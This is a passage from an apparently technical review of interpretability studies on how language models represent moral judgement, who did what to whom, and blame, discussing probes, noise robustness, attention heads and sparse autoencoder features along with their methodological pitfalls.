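All the other words cancel out, so this classifier cannot combine the changed word with its context. Any accuracy it reaches on the transfer test comes from the changed word alone.

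It could do quite well, because the moral sentence has the more pleasant wording in six of the eight sample pairs in the appendix: "protect" against "humiliate", "welcome" against "unwelcome", "safe" against "hurt", "provide for" against "deprive", "innocent" against "guilty", and "protect" against "expose". Most people wouldn't call "humiliate" neutral, though these words may be mild compared with "murder". "Protect" also appears in two different constructions, both times on the moral side.

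The other two samples, both from the target construction, count in Reblitz-Richardson's favour. In them, giving bread to a hungry stranger is moral and giving it to a wealthy one is not. "Wealthy" is arguably the more pleasant word, so a classifier that relied only on pleasantness should fail here. If the remaining target pairs are similar, pleasantness alone probably doesn't explain transfer of at least 0.80 on every construction. Other lexical explanations are still possible. For example, "hungry" and "innocent" both often describe people who deserve help, and static embeddings could reflect that similarity.

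Running the baseline would resolve much of this uncertainty. If static embeddings also scored around 0.8, the transfer result would be much weaker evidence that the model combines words. If they scored around 0.6, the compositional claim would be much stronger than it is now.

Better sentences would help even more. Reblitz-Richardson describes the changed words as ones whose moral status "flips in context", but in the printed samples no word appears on both the moral and the immoral side. One of the samples has a senator adding an amendment to protect or expose whistleblowers. Adding embezzlers to the design would make the same words flip:

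| | whistleblowers | embezzlers |
|---|---|---|
| protect | moral | immoral |
| expose | immoral | moral |

A classifier that adds up a score for each word can't rank both the whistleblower pair and the embezzler pair correctly, because it would have to score "protect" above "expose" for the first and below it for the second. A probe that ranked both pairs correctly, on words it had not trained on, would show that the hidden states contain information about the combination of words.

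The name "role reversal" could also mislead a reader interested in blame, because the printed examples do not swap the agent and the patient. The prisoner changes from innocent to guilty, but the judge frees him in both versions. These items therefore do not test whether the model tracks who did what to whom.

Reblitz-Richardson describes three further controls for the original 240 pairs. A leave-lexeme-out split would remove every pair containing a word such as "betray" from training and then test the probe on those pairs. Paraphrase transfer would test the probe on reworded sentences. An adversarial word swap would build pairs in which a surface feature, such as sentence length or the position of the moral word, no longer predicts the label. The first version of the paper promised results for all three and estimated that they would take four to six hours on a laptop. The revised version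 reports none of these results. In it, Reblitz-Richardson argues that the transfer test already covers the leave-lexeme-out split and the word swap, and leaves paraphrases to future work.

This argument is only partly convincing. Transfer to new constructions makes it unlikely that the probe depends on particular words, but it could still depend on a broader property such as pleasantness. The transfer evidence also concerns different sentences with different labels. Researchers have not yet tested the probe that separates "betrayed" from "greeted" on verbs deliberately kept out of its training.

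### How much noise the probe can tolerate

Once accuracy is close to its maximum, it can no longer show changes in the model. Reblitz-Richardson therefore introduces a second measure, fragility. After training the probe on ordinary hidden states, she or he adds random noise to the test sentences' hidden states and increases it until accuracy falls below 0.6. The noise level at that point is the critical noise, and a low value means the distinction is fragile. Reblitz-Richardson tests five noise levels, from 0.1 to 10, and records 10 if accuracy never falls below 0.6.

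For a linear probe, the measure has a simple geometric meaning. Let d be the distance from a correctly classified sentence to the probe's boundary, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The probability that the sentence stays on the correct side is

P(correct) = Φ(d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If all sentences were equally far from the boundary, accuracy would fall to 0.6 when σ was about four times d. Critical noise therefore mostly measures how far the two groups lie from the boundary, whereas accuracy only counts how many sentences are on the right side of it.

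On the 240 moral pairs, average accuracy hardly changed between steps 4,000 and 36,000. Over the same period, the critical noise of the early layers fell from 10 to 1.8, while that of the late layers stayed at 10. In another experiment, Reblitz-Richardson further trained the checkpoint from step 1,000 on one of three texts: fables and fairy tales, repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or writing by Darwin. Final accuracies were almost identical (0.74, 0.75 and 0.75), but the average critical noise was 7.4 for the stories, 5.6 for the repeated statements and 6.9 for Darwin. Repeating moral rules seems to have left the distinction easier to disrupt. The evidence is weak, however, because the paper reports no repeat runs and all three accuracies are below the lexical floor of 0.86.

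Raw critical noise has a further problem. If every number in a layer doubles, the distance to the boundary doubles too, and so does the critical noise, although the two groups are no better separated relative to the size of the hidden states. A layer can therefore look robust merely because its numbers are large. The correction is to express the noise as a multiple of the layer's typical activation size, measured by the root mean square:

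σ = k × RMS(layer)

and then to compare values of k. The follow-up shows how much this can matter. Reblitz-Richardson compared OLMo-2 1B with OLMoE, a model that sends each word through a few of its many specialised subnetworks. With raw noise, OLMo-2 tolerated about 2.3 times as much as OLMoE, but after the correction the ratio was about 1.2. Most of the apparent difference in robustness was a difference in scale. The follow-up also averaged over ten random draws of noise, because a single draw gave unstable values for individual layers.

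Fragility can show how firmly the hidden states separate two groups of sentences but, like accuracy, it can't show which difference between the groups the separation reflects. The separation could be extremely robust even if it reflected only whether the verbs are pleasant or unpleasant.

The two measures also don't show that the model uses the distinction. In an exploratory experiment on a larger model, OLMo-3 7B, Reblitz-Richardson changed the hidden states and measured the effect on the output. At the end of training, changes at the first layer had the strongest effect, whereas the probe was most accurate around the middle of the network. The exact position of that peak is unreliable, because many layers had nearly perfect accuracy. The strong effect at the first layer is also compatible with a lexical explanation, since a word's hidden state there still mostly reflects which word it is.

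### What a label for the whole sentence leaves out

The moral/neutral probe gives each sentence a single number. It shows that OLMo's hidden states distinguish sentences with morally loaded words from matched sentences without them, somewhat better than word counts do. The second set adds reasonable evidence that the hidden states also reflect whether a motive or a consequence is good or bad, at least in one small model and in English. The transfer test has not yet been repeated on OLMo-3 7B or on a current chatbot.

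The labels don't show who is to blame. "She betrayed the woman" and "The woman betrayed her" would both be labeled moral, although a different person is at fault in each. A probe that is never trained to distinguish them can reach perfect accuracy while giving both the same score. Changing "betrayed" to "greeted" also has the same problem as changing "killed" to "hugged", because it alters harm, wrongness and blame together.

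The moral/immoral labels of the second set narrow this down somewhat, because they concern whether an act was right, but they still describe the act as a whole. A label for blame would have to apply to a person, so that it moves from "she" to "the woman" when the sentence becomes "The woman betrayed her."

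## Whether models track who did what to whom

A model has to track who betrayed whom to judge reliably who is to blame. Otherwise, it can correctly move the blame from "she" to "the woman" only by luck.

A reader can identify the agent from word order, grammar or knowledge of what usually happens. In "The boy kicked the ball", all three give the same answer. In "Anna killed Mary", knowing what usually happens doesn't help, because either woman could have killed the other. In "Mary was killed by Anna", a reader who relied on word order would pick the wrong person. Sentences like the last two are therefore the best test of whether a model uses grammar to work out roles.

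### Exchanging the lawyer and the author

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote four variants of each of 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author", in which either person could plausibly have saved the other.

| Variant | Example | Same roles? | Same grammar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | The attorney rescued the writer. | yes | yes |
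| Passive | The author was saved by the lawyer. | yes | no |
| Role swap | The author saved the lawyer. | no | yes |
| All three changes | The attorney was rescued by the writer. | no | no |

The researchers ran the sentences through four models: BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon. The models range in size from BERT, with 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to Persimmon, with 8 billion. All four had learned only to predict words, without the later training on human feedback that chatbots receive. The researchers used one hidden state as a summary of each sentence, taken from a special token in BERT and from the full stop in the others. They then measured its cosine similarity to the summary of the original sentence.

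In all four models, the role swap was closer to the original than the passive was. The passive would be closer if these summaries mainly reflected who did what to whom. The pattern was weakest in Llama 2, where it still appeared in most sentences (95% confidence interval 77% to 91%).

People gave the opposite answer. Denning and colleagues asked 120 participants to rate how similar pairs of sentences were, from 1 (completely different) to 100 (identical). Participants rated the passive version as no less similar to the original than the version with synonyms, and the version with swapped roles as no more similar to the original than the version with all three changes.

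This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. People who rate similarity will mostly think about meaning and ignore grammar, whereas cosine similarity counts everything in the hidden state. To see how much this matters, suppose a state consists of a grammar part with a squared length of 4 and a role part with a squared length of 1, at right angles to each other. Swapping the roles reverses the role part, and the passive replaces the grammar part with an unrelated one. The similarities to the original are then

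role swap: (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6

passive: (0 + 1)/5 = 0.2

This reproduces the pattern in the four models, even though a probe that reads only the role part would identify the agent every time. The experiment therefore shows that roles influence these states less than grammar does, but it can't show that roles are missing from them.

### Searching the hidden states and the attention heads

Denning and colleagues ran a second experiment to look for role information that overall similarity might hide. With only actives and passives, a classifier could succeed by, for example, checking the order of the nouns and whether the word "by" appears. They therefore used 12 constructions, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". They wrote each construction with both role assignments and 50 sets of words, for a total of 1,200 sentences.

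A linear classifier predicted whether the roles in two sentences matched, using the difference between the sentences' hidden states. It was trained on ten constructions and tested on the other two, for all 66 possible held-out pairs. Accuracy was often above chance (0.5) but mostly below 0.6. The best layer, in GPT-2, averaged between 0.59 and 0.67, with results from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which constructions were held out. For comparison, 70.3% of human participants rated a pair with matching roles as more similar than a pair with opposite roles.

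Denning and colleagues had more success with attention heads, the components that set how much each word's hidden state draws on the other words. They could test these only in BERT, because in the other three models a word cannot draw on later words. The best head reached an accuracy of 0.79. In most constructions, it put more weight from the verb on the agent than on the recipient, regardless of their order. Because this head was selected from 144, 0.79 probably overstates its accuracy a little, but several others also did well. The researchers did not test whether the heads affect BERT's output.

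The low accuracy for hidden states may partly reflect the classifier's task, which is harder than finding the agent. Suppose a state contains +r when the man is the giver and −r when the woman is. The difference between two sentences is then 0 if the givers match, and +2r or −2r if they don't, depending on which sentence comes first. Because the matching pairs lie between the two groups of mismatched pairs, one flat boundary can correctly classify at most 75% of an even mixture of matching and mismatched pairs, even though each state identifies the giver perfectly.

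Denning and colleagues don't say how they ordered the pairs. Their classifier's accuracy sometimes exceeded 75%, so the ordering cannot explain all of the result. They acknowledge that the hidden states could encode roles in a form that a linear classifier misses. An accuracy of 60% is therefore a poor estimate of how much role information the hidden states contain.

### What averaging does to roles

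The moral probe of Reblitz-Richardson averages the hidden states of all the words in a sentence, and this can remove roles entirely. Suppose a model marks roles by adding a list of numbers a to the state of whichever word is the agent, and p to the state of the patient. The averages for two opposite sentences are

Anna killed Mary: [(Anna + a) + killed + (Mary + p)] / 3

Mary killed Anna: [(Mary + a) + killed + (Anna + p)] / 3

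These sums have the same terms in a different order, so the average doesn't show which word has which role, even though each word's own state does. The average can differ only if the role mark depends on which word carries it, or if some word's state records the combination of name and role.

Real hidden states are less tidy than this. Denning and colleagues got much the same results when they repeated their similarity analysis with averaged states instead of a single token's, so averaging may not make things much worse in practice. But most chatbots, like GPT-2, process text from left to right, so the state for "Anna" in "Anna killed Mary" is computed before the model processes "killed Mary" and cannot contain her role in the killing. Averaging mixes that state with later ones that can contain her role.

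The moral/neutral labels don't depend on who harmed whom, but anyone training a probe to identify the person at fault would first need to show that the states they use differ reliably between "Anna killed Mary" and "Mary killed Anna". Reading the state at the full stop is safer than averaging over the sentence, because the model has processed every word by that point.

### Nouns bound to roles

A study from August 2026 is more encouraging about the full stop. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, used sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef". With 77 occupations and five verbs, there are 77 × 77 × 5 = 29,645 of them. They tested whether a formula that binds each word to a role could reconstruct the model's hidden state h:

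h ≈ W · vec(actor ⊗ subject + see ⊗ verb + chef ⊗ object) + b

Here each word and each role is a learned list of numbers. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, vec turns the resulting grid back into a list, and W and b are learned as well. Exchanging the actor and the chef changes the reconstructed state by

W · vec((chef − actor) ⊗ (subject − object))

The more the lists for "subject" and "object" differ, the more a role swap changes the state. If the lists were identical, the change would be zero and the formula would describe only a collection of words.

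The formula explained 90% to 94% of the variation in three sentence-embedding models. In three language models (Qwen3-8B, OLMo-2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B), it explained 64% to 74% at the full stop. In a harder test of the embedding models, Zhang and McCoy removed seven nouns from subject position and seven others from object position during training. The formula still explained 95% of the variation in sentences with the missing combinations.

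Those percentages don't show how much of the fit comes from roles, because a formula that only recorded which words are present might also fit fairly well. The linear probes are better evidence. In the embedding models, they correctly identified the subject and the object from 77 occupations in at least 96% of test sentences. If the state recorded only that an actor and a chef were involved, a probe would be right about which was the subject only about half the time.

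However, all of these sentences are active, so the subject is always both the agent and the first noun. A model that stored "first noun" and "second noun" would do just as well. The study therefore shows that the states preserve the order of the nouns, which is necessary for detecting a role swap, but it doesn't show whether they represent the agent independently of position.

Zhang and McCoy also tested whether changing the hidden states changed the models' answers. They gave the models "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which should continue with "actor". They then patched in hidden states from the same text with "linguist" in place of "actor", and at certain positions this moved the answer towards "linguist". Changes calculated from the formula had almost exactly the same effect as ordinary patching, with correlations above 0.999 in all three models.

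This is good evidence that the formula captures something the models use, but weaker evidence that they track roles. The second sentence already mentions the student and the missing word is always the other noun, so a model can get it right by naming the noun that hasn't been repeated. A continuation such as "the one who was seen is the" would rule out that shortcut. The five verbs were "see", "help", "visit", "teach" and "call", so the study didn't test harm directly.

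### When the usual agent is the wrong one

Researchers can also ask a model directly who did what to whom. In *Syntax and Semantics Meet in the "Middle"*, Tjuatja, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked models whether a noun was an agent or a patient, including in odd sentences such as "Something writes this author easily", where the author is the one being written. One version of GPT-3 did extremely well, far better than the other models. But the sentences with an object were all active, so here too a noun's position in those sentences was enough to identify its role.

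*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tests models on sentences with clauses nested inside each other, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed", which make word order less useful for working out who did what. The 360 sentences have one to six levels of nesting. Half describe plausible events and half implausible ones, such as a mailman prescribing medicine. On questions like "Who startled the dog?", the three models tested (DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) averaged 74.6% on plausible sentences and 59.5% on implausible ones.

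Across all types of question, there was little difference at one or two levels of nesting, and the gap grew from the third level on. Claude's results on the easiest questions, which ask who acted and what they did, show how much depends on depth and on whether the model reasons before it answers:

| Nesting | Reasoning | Plausible | Implausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 level | off | 99.2% | 95.4% |
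| 1 level | on | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 6 levels | off | 80.9% | 43.0% |
| 6 levels | on | 94.6% | 91.9% |

Without reasoning, Claude appears to have relied more on what usually happens as the grammar became harder. Some of the gap may have other causes, because the implausible sentences also contain rarer combinations of words, like an elephant that neighs. Madhusudan and colleagues accept this and argue that such associations are part of what makes a sentence plausible. But Gemini clearly relied on what usually happens in one answer, which stated that "no one in this sentence directly reads rights to the mailman" when the sentence said that a teacher did.

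A model can make the same mistake without nested clauses. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (Emura and Sugawara, 2026) gave models statements such as "The cocktail blended the bartender", followed by two unrelated statements, and asked "Did the bartender blend the cocktail?" In one condition, the models also had to solve sums placed between the words. This widened the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible sentences for GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, although o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100% throughout. Four other models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, were generally less accurate when the sums were present, even when told to ignore them.

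People showed a similar tendency. When they had to do the sums, their accuracy fell from 92% to 75% on implausible sentences and from 95% to 82% on plausible ones, though only 14 participants remained after screening. The study can't show how often models fail without the distraction, because Emura and Sugawara included only models that already scored at least 70% on implausible sentences without it. They also dropped constructions on which a model scored below 80%.

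No published study appears to have tested this with sentences about harm. An example would be "The patient killed the surgeon", in which the hospital patient is the agent. Given the evidence above, a recent model should usually interpret this sentence correctly when it stands alone. Mistakes are more likely in a long prompt with other tasks, where a model that relies on who usually does what to whom might take the surgeon for the killer and blame the victim.

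Swapping the surgeon and the patient in a sentence also changes what readers imagine. "The surgeon killed the patient" suggests a mistake during an operation, while "The patient killed the surgeon" suggests an attack. A model that tracks the roles correctly could therefore still blame the surgeon less for killing the patient than the patient for killing the surgeon. A researcher who saw only the blame scores might conclude that the model had failed to follow the swap. Asking the model "Who died?" before asking about blame would show whether it had.

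Using names instead of occupations avoids most of this, but not all of it when one name is a man's and the other a woman's, because people readily chose the man as the cause of violence in the pronoun task.

### Weakly represented, or missed by the measure?

The weak results of Denning and colleagues may mean that word prediction gives models only a faint representation of roles, or that models represent roles in a form that similarity scores and pairwise classifiers don't detect.

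Some evidence from other methods supports the view that models faintly represent who did what to whom. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four small models on Wikipedia text and then tested them on questions such as "Who took a walk?" With the main network frozen, the overlap between predicted and correct answers was 36% to 45%, compared with 24% to 26% for untrained networks. Training the whole network on the task raised the overlap to between 45% and 66%. These models had therefore learned part of what the task requires from predicting words. But the largest had only about 80 million parameters, fewer than BERT, so the results are weak evidence about modern systems.

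The passive also remains difficult for some models. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people and models had to generalise between active and passive sentences with an invented verb, "blorked". People were about equally accurate on both, while the models were reliably less accurate on passives. The invented verb makes this a strict test of grammar because models can't rely on familiar phrases. A test of how models assign blame doesn't need to be that strict, since "killed" is in every model's training data.

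The second explanation seems more likely for short sentences with familiar verbs. Claude could hardly have scored above 95% on singly nested implausible sentences without some record of who did what, and Zhang and McCoy's probes show that a single state can preserve the order of two nouns almost perfectly. But the two explanations are partly compatible. Roles could be easy to recover from the right place and still make up a small part of the hidden state, which would fit with models losing track of them when a task gets harder.

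If a blame probe's score stays the same after a role swap, the model may not have tracked the roles, or the probe may be reading a state that barely encodes them. Training a probe to identify the agent in active sentences and testing it on passive ones would help distinguish these explanations. If the probe picks Anna in "Mary was killed by Anna", the state contains her role, but if it picks Mary, it has only learned to find the first noun. The four-sentence calculation in the validation sequence applies the same idea to blame.

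The newest models in the studies of implausible sentences date from 2025, and no study appears to have tested the leading models of 2026 on sentences about harm with the roles reversed. Anyone with access to those models can ask them who killed whom, and the models will probably answer more accurately than their predecessors. Checking their hidden states is harder because the companies that sell the most capable models mostly don't let outsiders inspect them.

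## Moral judgement or any judgement of good and bad

A model can correctly identify Anna as Mary's killer and still respond negatively to the sentence without assigning blame, because Mary's death is bad whoever caused it. If researchers find a part of the model that makes its answer negative, they need to know whether that part is specific to judging conduct or contributes to every judgement of good and bad, including whether a harvest was good.

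Liga and colleagues designed their study around this problem. They built on *Which neurons nudge normative stance?* (Liga and Yu, 2025), which used pairs of prompts that end in "is morally" and call for opposite judgements. One such pair contrasts lying to save innocent lives with lying to save your public face. Liga and Yu identified the neurons whose activity differed most between the two prompts in a pair and used them to push the model's answer up or down. They used neutral prompts as controls.

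Neutral controls don't show which property of a moral prompt a component responds to. The prompt about lying concerns a moral matter, requires a judgement of someone's conduct and contains the cue word "morally". A neutral prompt about the weather does none of these, so a component that responds only to the prompt about lying could be responding to any of the three.

### Separating morality, conduct and the word "morally"

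The new study uses pairs of short phrases with a better and a worse version, which differ in one to three tokens.

| Kind of pair | Better / worse version | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground | 80 |
| Prudential (one's own interests) | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip | 37 |
| Etiquette | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party | 22 |
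| Aesthetic | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion | 24 |
| Epistemic (reasoning and evidence) | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it | 24 |
| Descriptive | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought | 40 |

Liga and colleagues call the four middle kinds of pairs "normative". Like the moral pairs, these express judgements of what someone does, but by a standard other than morality. The descriptive pairs express no judgement of anyone. Each phrase appears once before "is morally" and once before "is" alone.

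In both cases, two fixed sentences come first, one calling a sunny day at the beach good and the other calling a flat tyre bad. They are included because models rarely follow a bare "is" with a word of praise or criticism. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, such words had 2% to 16% of the probability without the two sentences and 31% to 63% with them.

The three explanations now predict different results. A component that responds to moral content should matter more for the crying child than for the tent, whichever ending the prompt has. If it responds to any judgement of conduct, it should matter equally for the child and the tent, and less for the harvest. If it responds to the word "morally", it should matter for every phrase that precedes the word, including the harvest, and for none when the word is missing.

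The test depends on correct labels, so five people fluent in English rated 242 candidate pairs. They didn't know which category a pair belonged to, that the pairs formed groups, or what the researchers expected. They chose the better version in each pair and said whether the comparison involved judging anyone's action, choice or work. If it did, they rated from 0 to 3 how much the difference between the versions depended on each of the five standards.

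Liga and colleagues set the rule for keeping a pair before they collected any ratings. At least four of the five raters had to choose the intended version as better, and at least four had to see the intended kind of standard. The median moral rating also had to be 2 or more for a moral pair and 1 or less for any other. Of the 242 pairs, 227 passed. The remaining moral pairs had an average moral rating of 2.8, and the remaining normative pairs averaged 0.2. In the 15 rejected pairs, a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one.

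Five raters is a small panel, but these checks are stricter than the checks on most sentences used in this field. For example, automatic filters and a language model checked the "betrayed" and "greeted" pairs. The team also wrote down its hypotheses and how it would interpret each outcome before any model processed the new pairs.

### How much one attention head contributes

The study's score adds up the probabilities of 14 positive words that could come next and subtracts those of 14 negative words:

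S = P(acceptable, right, good, ...) − P(unacceptable, wrong, bad, ...)

Suppose a model gives a score of 0.30 to the phrase about comforting the child and −0.10 to the phrase about mocking the child. The gap of 0.40 is the model's preference for comforting. Activation patching measures how much one attention head contributes. If copying that head's output from the comforting version into the mocking version raises the score from −0.10 to −0.03, the head's effect on this pair is 0.07.

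Comparing such effects between pairs is misleading, because on some pairs almost every head has a large effect. Liga and colleagues therefore divide each head's effect by the total for all heads on the same pair, ignoring plus and minus signs:

share of head h = |effect of h| / sum of |effects| over all heads

If the effects of all 512 heads add up to 3.5, the head in the example has a share of 0.07/3.5, or 2%. An equal share would be 0.2%, so this head's effect is ten times the average. The total can exceed the gap of 0.40 because the researcher replaces one head at a time while the others keep working. These invented numbers are close to the real averages for the original moral pairs in Llama-3.2-1B.

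### The same heads for a theft and a badly cut hedge

The researchers tested 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Half were base models and half their instruction-tuned versions. In each model, they had already used an older set of moral pairs to select ten heads that seemed specific to morality. They then compared the combined share of those ten heads on the new moral and normative pairs:

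ratio = share on moral pairs / share on normative pairs

With "morally" in the prompt, the ratio for all models together was 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, it was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). The team had decided in advance to treat an interval entirely between 0.8 and 1.25 as showing no meaningful preference for moral content, and both intervals fall within that range. The lower ratio suggests that the heads contribute slightly less to moral judgements than to the others.

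The ten heads do matter, though, and they don't depend on the word "morally". Without it, their share was still four to five times that of ten random heads. When the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with their averages, the gap on moral pairs typically shrank by 23% with the word and 18% without it, and the gap on normative pairs by 28% and 21%. Removing ten random heads shrank the gap by about 1%.

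The team then repeated the removal on 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark by other researchers. Some scenarios are acceptable, such as training an enormous dog to shake hands, and others are unacceptable, such as smothering a crying baby. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37% to 39%, depending on the prompt, while removing random heads reduced it by 1% to 3%. This is good evidence that the result isn't an artifact of how the team worded its own phrases.

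The heads were less consistently important when models had to choose between two versions labelled A and B. Removing them typically reduced the preference on moral pairs by 24%, but this reduction was larger than the one from removing any of the random sets of heads in only 6 of the 14 models. In two instruction-tuned models, the preference grew. "Who is to blame, Anna or Mary?" is also a choice between two options, so the heads that help a model to continue with "wrong" may not be the ones that help it to answer "Anna".

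### When something bad merely happens to someone

The second explanation, that the heads respond to judgements of conduct by any standard, fits best so far. The heads' share was about a fifth larger on normative pairs than on descriptive pairs, but this is not clear support for that explanation. All 40 descriptive pairs are about things, such as harvests and strawberries, so the difference could come from judging conduct or simply from mentioning a person.

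To find out, Liga and colleagues wrote additional descriptive pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is at issue. One pair is "Winning the raffle at the village fair" and "Losing the raffle at the village fair". The table gives the ratios between the heads' shares, with 95% intervals.

| Comparison | Without "morally" | With "morally" |
|---|---|---|
| Judged conduct / something happens to a person | 1.00 (0.92 to 1.09) | 1.11 (1.04 to 1.19) |
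| Something happens to a person / a thing is good or bad | 1.22 (1.11 to 1.32) | 1.08 (1.01 to 1.15) |

Without the cue "morally" in the prompt, losing a raffle engaged these heads as much as forgetting to pack the tent. The whole difference was between sentences about people and sentences about things. Moral pairs had 0.90 times the share of normative pairs, so they engaged the heads slightly less than raffles and similar events did. With the cue, judged conduct had a somewhat larger share, but about half of the original difference still came from the mention of a person.

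This is the study's most important result for sentences about harm. Heads that make a model's response more positive when "hugged" replaces "killed" may be responding only to what happens to Mary, not to Anna's guilt. A measure of blame should respond more to murder than to theft, but these heads probably would too, because murder is worse for the victim.

The flood and missed-shot sentences in the first section's table would help separate these possibilities. Heads that track misfortune should respond strongly to "The flood killed Mary" and weakly to "Anna shot at Mary and missed", while heads that track blame should do the reverse.

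The raffle result has its own limits. Three language models checked these pairs, keeping 58 of 66, whereas people had checked the main set. The analysis was also exploratory rather than part of the original plan. More importantly, a share measures how the work is divided among the heads, not how strongly the model reacts. A model could respond far more strongly to cruelty than to a lost raffle while relying on the same heads in the same proportions. Liga and colleagues also say they can't tell exactly what any head computes. The result therefore doesn't show that models confuse bad luck with guilt, but a researcher who finds these heads active can infer very little about which of the two the model is responding to.

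### "Moral" features that follow the last word

Many researchers look for moral concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned collection. They call these patterns features and often name them after the texts that activate them. Liga and colleagues used 14 such collections, which covered seven of their models. In each collection, they found 37 to 222 features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones.

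It would be natural to call these moral features. But the moral prompts ended in "morally" and most of the neutral ones in "typically". The researchers exchanged the endings in one model and measured the average activation of 91 of the features:

| | Ending in "morally" | Neutral ending |
|---|---|---|
| Moral phrase | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral phrase | 0.096 | 0.001 |

The ending affects the features' activation far more than the phrase does, and the new pairs showed the same result in all 14 collections. When followed by "morally", descriptive phrases such as the one about the harvest activated the features 70% to 99% as much as moral phrases did. Without "morally", moral phrases activated the features only 1% to 33% as much as they did with it.

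As the final word, "ethically" produced about four fifths of the activation of "morally", "socially" about half and "logically" about a third. Opening the prompt with "Morally speaking" and ending it in "is" had hardly any effect, so the features respond mostly to the last word.

These results are better evidence about the feature collections than about the models. The collections reconstruct a single prompt fairly well but miss most of what changes between the two versions of a pair, so the models could have features that respond to moral content but are missing from the collections.

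The word "morally" also affects how many features a search finds. With it in the prompt, 12 of the 14 collections had more features that separate moral from normative pairs than features that separate the normative kinds from one another. Without it, only three did. A researcher who asks "Who is morally responsible?" may therefore find internal signs of morality that the wording of the question produced. Asking the question without "morally", and asking it with "morally" about a harmless sentence, would reveal most of this effect.

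### Models know that a matter is moral, but this barely changes the verdict

The models can distinguish the five standards, although the ten heads contribute about equally to moral and other verdicts. Liga and colleagues gave the models five worked examples, then had them complete phrases such as "Comforting a crying child at the playground is a matter of". Among the words for the five standards, the one each model rated most probable matched the annotators' choice in 81% to 92% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing.

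To measure how much this knowledge affects the verdict, the team removed the part of the hidden state that points towards moral words such as "ethics" in the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters. In seven of them, this reduced the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2% to 11%, and reduced it less or not at all for other pairs. In the same study, removing the ten general heads reduced the preference by about a fifth.

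The researchers also wrote 23 pairs of phrases that differ only in who bears the consequences. In one pair, a driver sets off without fastening either their child's seatbelt or their own. When asked what each phrase was a matter of, the models gave moral words more probability for the version that endangered someone else in 84% of pairs. The difference was less consistent in their verdicts of good or bad. The models separated good from bad more strongly when other people were at risk in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt ending, and no combination showed the opposite.

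The twins are encouraging for research on blame because they show that hidden states contain information about whether an act endangers others or only the person who acts. They don't test whether a model correctly identifies who is at fault, because the driver is at fault in both versions.

### Three ways to find a moral component by mistake

The ten heads at first seemed specific to morality, because on the older pairs their share was 1.3 to 2.1 times larger for moral prompts than for controls in 13 of the 14 models. Liga and colleagues attribute this kind of false impression to three mistakes, each of which could also lead researchers to wrongly label a head a "blame head".

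Comparing raw effects is a mistake. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on moral pairs than on controls. This reflects an overall difference between the two sets of prompts, since it isn't plausible that most of the model is devoted to morality. Dividing each head's effect by the total removes this difference.

Controls with a different format can make heads seem more specific to moral judgement than they are. The older controls ended in phrases like "is typically", and the researchers scored them with other answer words, such as "warm" and "cold" for the weather. The average head in Llama-3.2-1B had 2.25 times as much effect on moral pairs as on these controls. The ratio fell to 1.03 when the researchers compared moral pairs with normative pairs that had the same ending and answer words. The larger effect on moral pairs had come from the format or from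 the fact that the old controls judged nobody's conduct.

The third mistake is to test components on the same items used to select them. The heads with the highest values on a particular set of pairs have those values partly by chance. Testing on new pairs removes this bias, but heads selected on moral pairs may still have slightly higher values on other moral pairs than on other kinds of pair, because no two kinds involve each head to exactly the same degree.

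The researchers therefore ran the selection in both directions. They chose ten heads on half of the moral pairs and tested whether these heads favoured the other half over normative pairs. Then they did the same starting from normative pairs. With "morally" in the prompt, heads chosen on moral pairs favoured moral pairs by a factor of 1.04, and heads chosen on normative pairs favoured normative pairs by a factor of 1.01. Without "morally", the factors were 0.99 and 1.12. Heads chosen on moral pairs were thus no more specialised than heads chosen on normative pairs.

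A search for blame heads could copy this method by also selecting heads using sentences about misfortunes without a culprit. If these "misfortune heads" were as selective for misfortunes as the "blame heads" were for wrongdoing, there would be no reason to think the blame heads are specific to blame.

### Do models distinguish betrayal from cruelty?

A probe of blame that covers several kinds of harm should also be able to distinguish between types of wrong. Moral Foundations Theory places cruelty under care and betrayal under loyalty. Two studies from 2026 look for these categories in hidden states. Neither ends its texts with "morally", so both avoid the problem of that word acting as a cue.

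Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, used about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each of five foundations (theirs is a separate study from the one with the artillery practice). They added a similar set about breaches of social norms as a control. For each foundation, they computed a direction in the model's hidden states:

direction = average state for the foundation − average state for social norms

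They did this in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They then measured how far along each direction Reddit posts lay, using posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, posts about each foundation lay further along its direction than posts from the social-norm baseline, at least at the best layer.

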